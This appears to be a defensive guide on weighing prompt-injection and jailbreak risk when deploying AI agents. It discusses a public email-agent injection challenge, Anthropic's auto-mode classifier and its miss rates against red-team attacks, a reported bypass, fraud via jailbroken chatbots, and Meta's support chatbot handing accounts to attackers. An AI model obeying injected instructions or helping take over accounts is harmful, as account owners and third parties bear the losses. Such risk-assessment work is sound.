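In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval, a software developer, gave an AI agent an email address and invited the public to make it reveal a secret file. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with short instructions not to reveal credentials or run code from emails. About 2,000 people took part, and Willison (2026) reported in June that all 6,000 attempts had failed. Willison said this matched his impression that model developers' training was making attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying any system in which prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

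The attempts were not typical of a serious attack, so in the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the test cases did not match the future use. If the attempts had been typical and independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3/6,000, or 0.05%, and the property company's expected loss would be at most $50 a year. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), written after the first 4,000 emails, Irarrázaval explains that most people tried once and did not build up an exchange. The agent began to skip messages that looked like attacks, so patient attackers could not learn from its replies. After about 500 emails, it noted that it was probably part of a security exercise, a hint that an assistant would not get from one hostile email among 10,000 ordinary ones.

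The argument for wider use is based on comparing the system with the people who would otherwise supervise it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action, would have blocked 89%. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic turned auto mode on by default because of these results and the commissioned test in which none of 720 planted attacks succeeded. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

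The experiment is strong evidence against constantly asking people for approval, though it may exaggerate how careless people are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In separate trials with attacks written by the safety firm Apollo Research, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were designed to find the classifier's weak points, so 7% is not the rate in ordinary use.

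Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but he has doubts about how well it holds up against attackers. He wants more independent confirmation and, as with Lockdown Mode, prefers fixed limits, such as running the agent where it can't reach valuable data. A bypass of auto mode published a few weeks later supported his caution.

Anthropic and Willison disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, and Willison objects mainly to irreversible damage. They differ on data theft, which is irreversible. An Anthropic employee quoted by Willison listed it among the risks that are far lower with auto mode than with an average human reviewer.

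Suppose the company wants to rely on a low attack success rate alone to protect the passport copies. It accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that they leak, and it receives five hostile emails a year. The success rate then has to be below 0.02%. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 15,000 independent attempts without a success, made by attackers as good as the real ones. If the company received 50 hostile emails a year, they would need about 150,000. The 6,000 emails and the 720 attempts are both well below these numbers. The same results are more than sufficient for a recoverable loss, such as a wrongly booked repair.

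Very low rates therefore justify wider use where the company could repair the damage. For damage it couldn't repair, setting a fixed limit takes less work than doing enough testing to go without one.

### When outsiders bear the harm

The property company suffers at least part of the damage if its assistant fails, so it has a reason to be careful. This reason is much weaker when misuse of a system hurts people unconnected with the firm that offers it. For example, a small firm might offer the public a chatbot for writing letters, and some users might jailbreak it to write fraudulent ones.

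| Input | Value (all assumptions) | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | |
| Share in which the user seeks help with fraud | 1 in 5,000 | 200 attempts |
| Share of those attempts that succeed | 10% | 20 usable letters |
| Loss to the victims per letter | $3,000 | $60,000 lost by outsiders |
| Share of letters that someone traces to the firm | 1 in 20 | 1 complaint |
| Cost to the firm per complaint | $2,000 | $2,000 lost by the firm |

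Suppose a better safeguard would stop 80% of the successful attempts and cost $10,000 a year, including the loss of customers who leave because it refuses harmless letters. It would save the firm $1,600 and the victims $48,000. A firm that counted only its own expected loss would reject the safeguard, although it would prevent nearly five times as much harm as it costs.

Some determined fraudsters would use another chatbot if the safeguard stopped them, and the estimate should allow for this. If half of the fraudsters would have succeeded elsewhere, the safeguard prevents $24,000 of harm, which is still more than it costs. That share would fall as other firms improve their protections.

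The gap between $2,000 and $60,000 exists because most victims never learn where a letter came from and so can't claim anything from the firm. The firm owes them the same amount whether or not they find out. They get no benefit from the chatbot and never agreed to the risk. A person who connects their own mailbox for convenience takes on the benefit and the risk together, and may reasonably accept odds that a firm has no right to accept for strangers. OpenAI's guide likewise says that whoever deploys an agent is still responsible for the outcome.

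The harm may also fall on a firm's own customers. Willison describes how attackers took over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to link them to new email addresses. The attackers needed no clever jailbreak, because Meta had let the chatbot complete the whole recovery process. An owner could lose an account without ever using the chatbot. Low misuse rates would have offered little reassurance here, whereas a fixed rule requiring proof of ownership would have prevented the takeovers however the chatbot responded.

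Deployers should therefore enter the whole loss in the formula, whoever bears it. The property company's figure of $20,000, for example, includes its tenants' losses. Some harms, such as the letter-writing chatbot helping someone threaten a former partner, shouldn't be priced and multiplied by a probability. The firm should test the chatbot specifically on such requests and withdraw the feature if it can't keep the protection against them working.

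### Making the choice and setting a review date

"Use with approvals" is sensible only if there are few approvals and each concerns something that matters. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual requests. They probably rejected some plans just because they wanted something else, but the difference suggests that people read a proposal when it is worth reading. The property company should ask an employee to approve only the messages that contain personal documents or payment details. The approval screen should show the recipient and the attachment together.

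The next review should take place before the evidence is likely to be out of date. New models appear every few months, so a review after three months is reasonable for a system with access to private data. The review should happen sooner if the system gets a new model, safeguard or tool, access to more data, or less supervision, or if someone reports a successful attack on the same product. OpenAI's guide warns that an update can let a previously read-only connection make changes, and recommends keeping that ability switched off until someone has reviewed it.

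A year without an incident is not a good reason to relax the limits. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whose essay Willison discusses, compares the use of AI agents with the gradual acceptance of broken safety rules before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Organisations take shortcuts without having an accident, and eventually treat that as proof of safety. At the review, the company should look for new tests and new fixed limits, and expand the assistant's access only if it finds them.

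The table below gives a starting point. Restricting access means removing data, untrusted content or powers until the worst possible result is less serious. The company can then use the column one to the left. The property company starts in the right-hand column because its assistant's original permissions include access to passport copies. Once the assistant can't open those files or send anything by itself, the company can move to the middle column.

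| Evidence | Loss is small and easy to reverse | Loss is serious but recoverable | Loss is irreversible or falls mainly on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent adaptive test of the same surface, version and safeguards, with a low success rate | Use freely | Use with approvals | Restrict access |
| Only a static test, or a test of another surface, version or configuration | Use freely, with occasional checks | Restrict access | Do not use |
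| No figures, or only a label or a general assurance | Use with approvals | Restrict access | Do not use |
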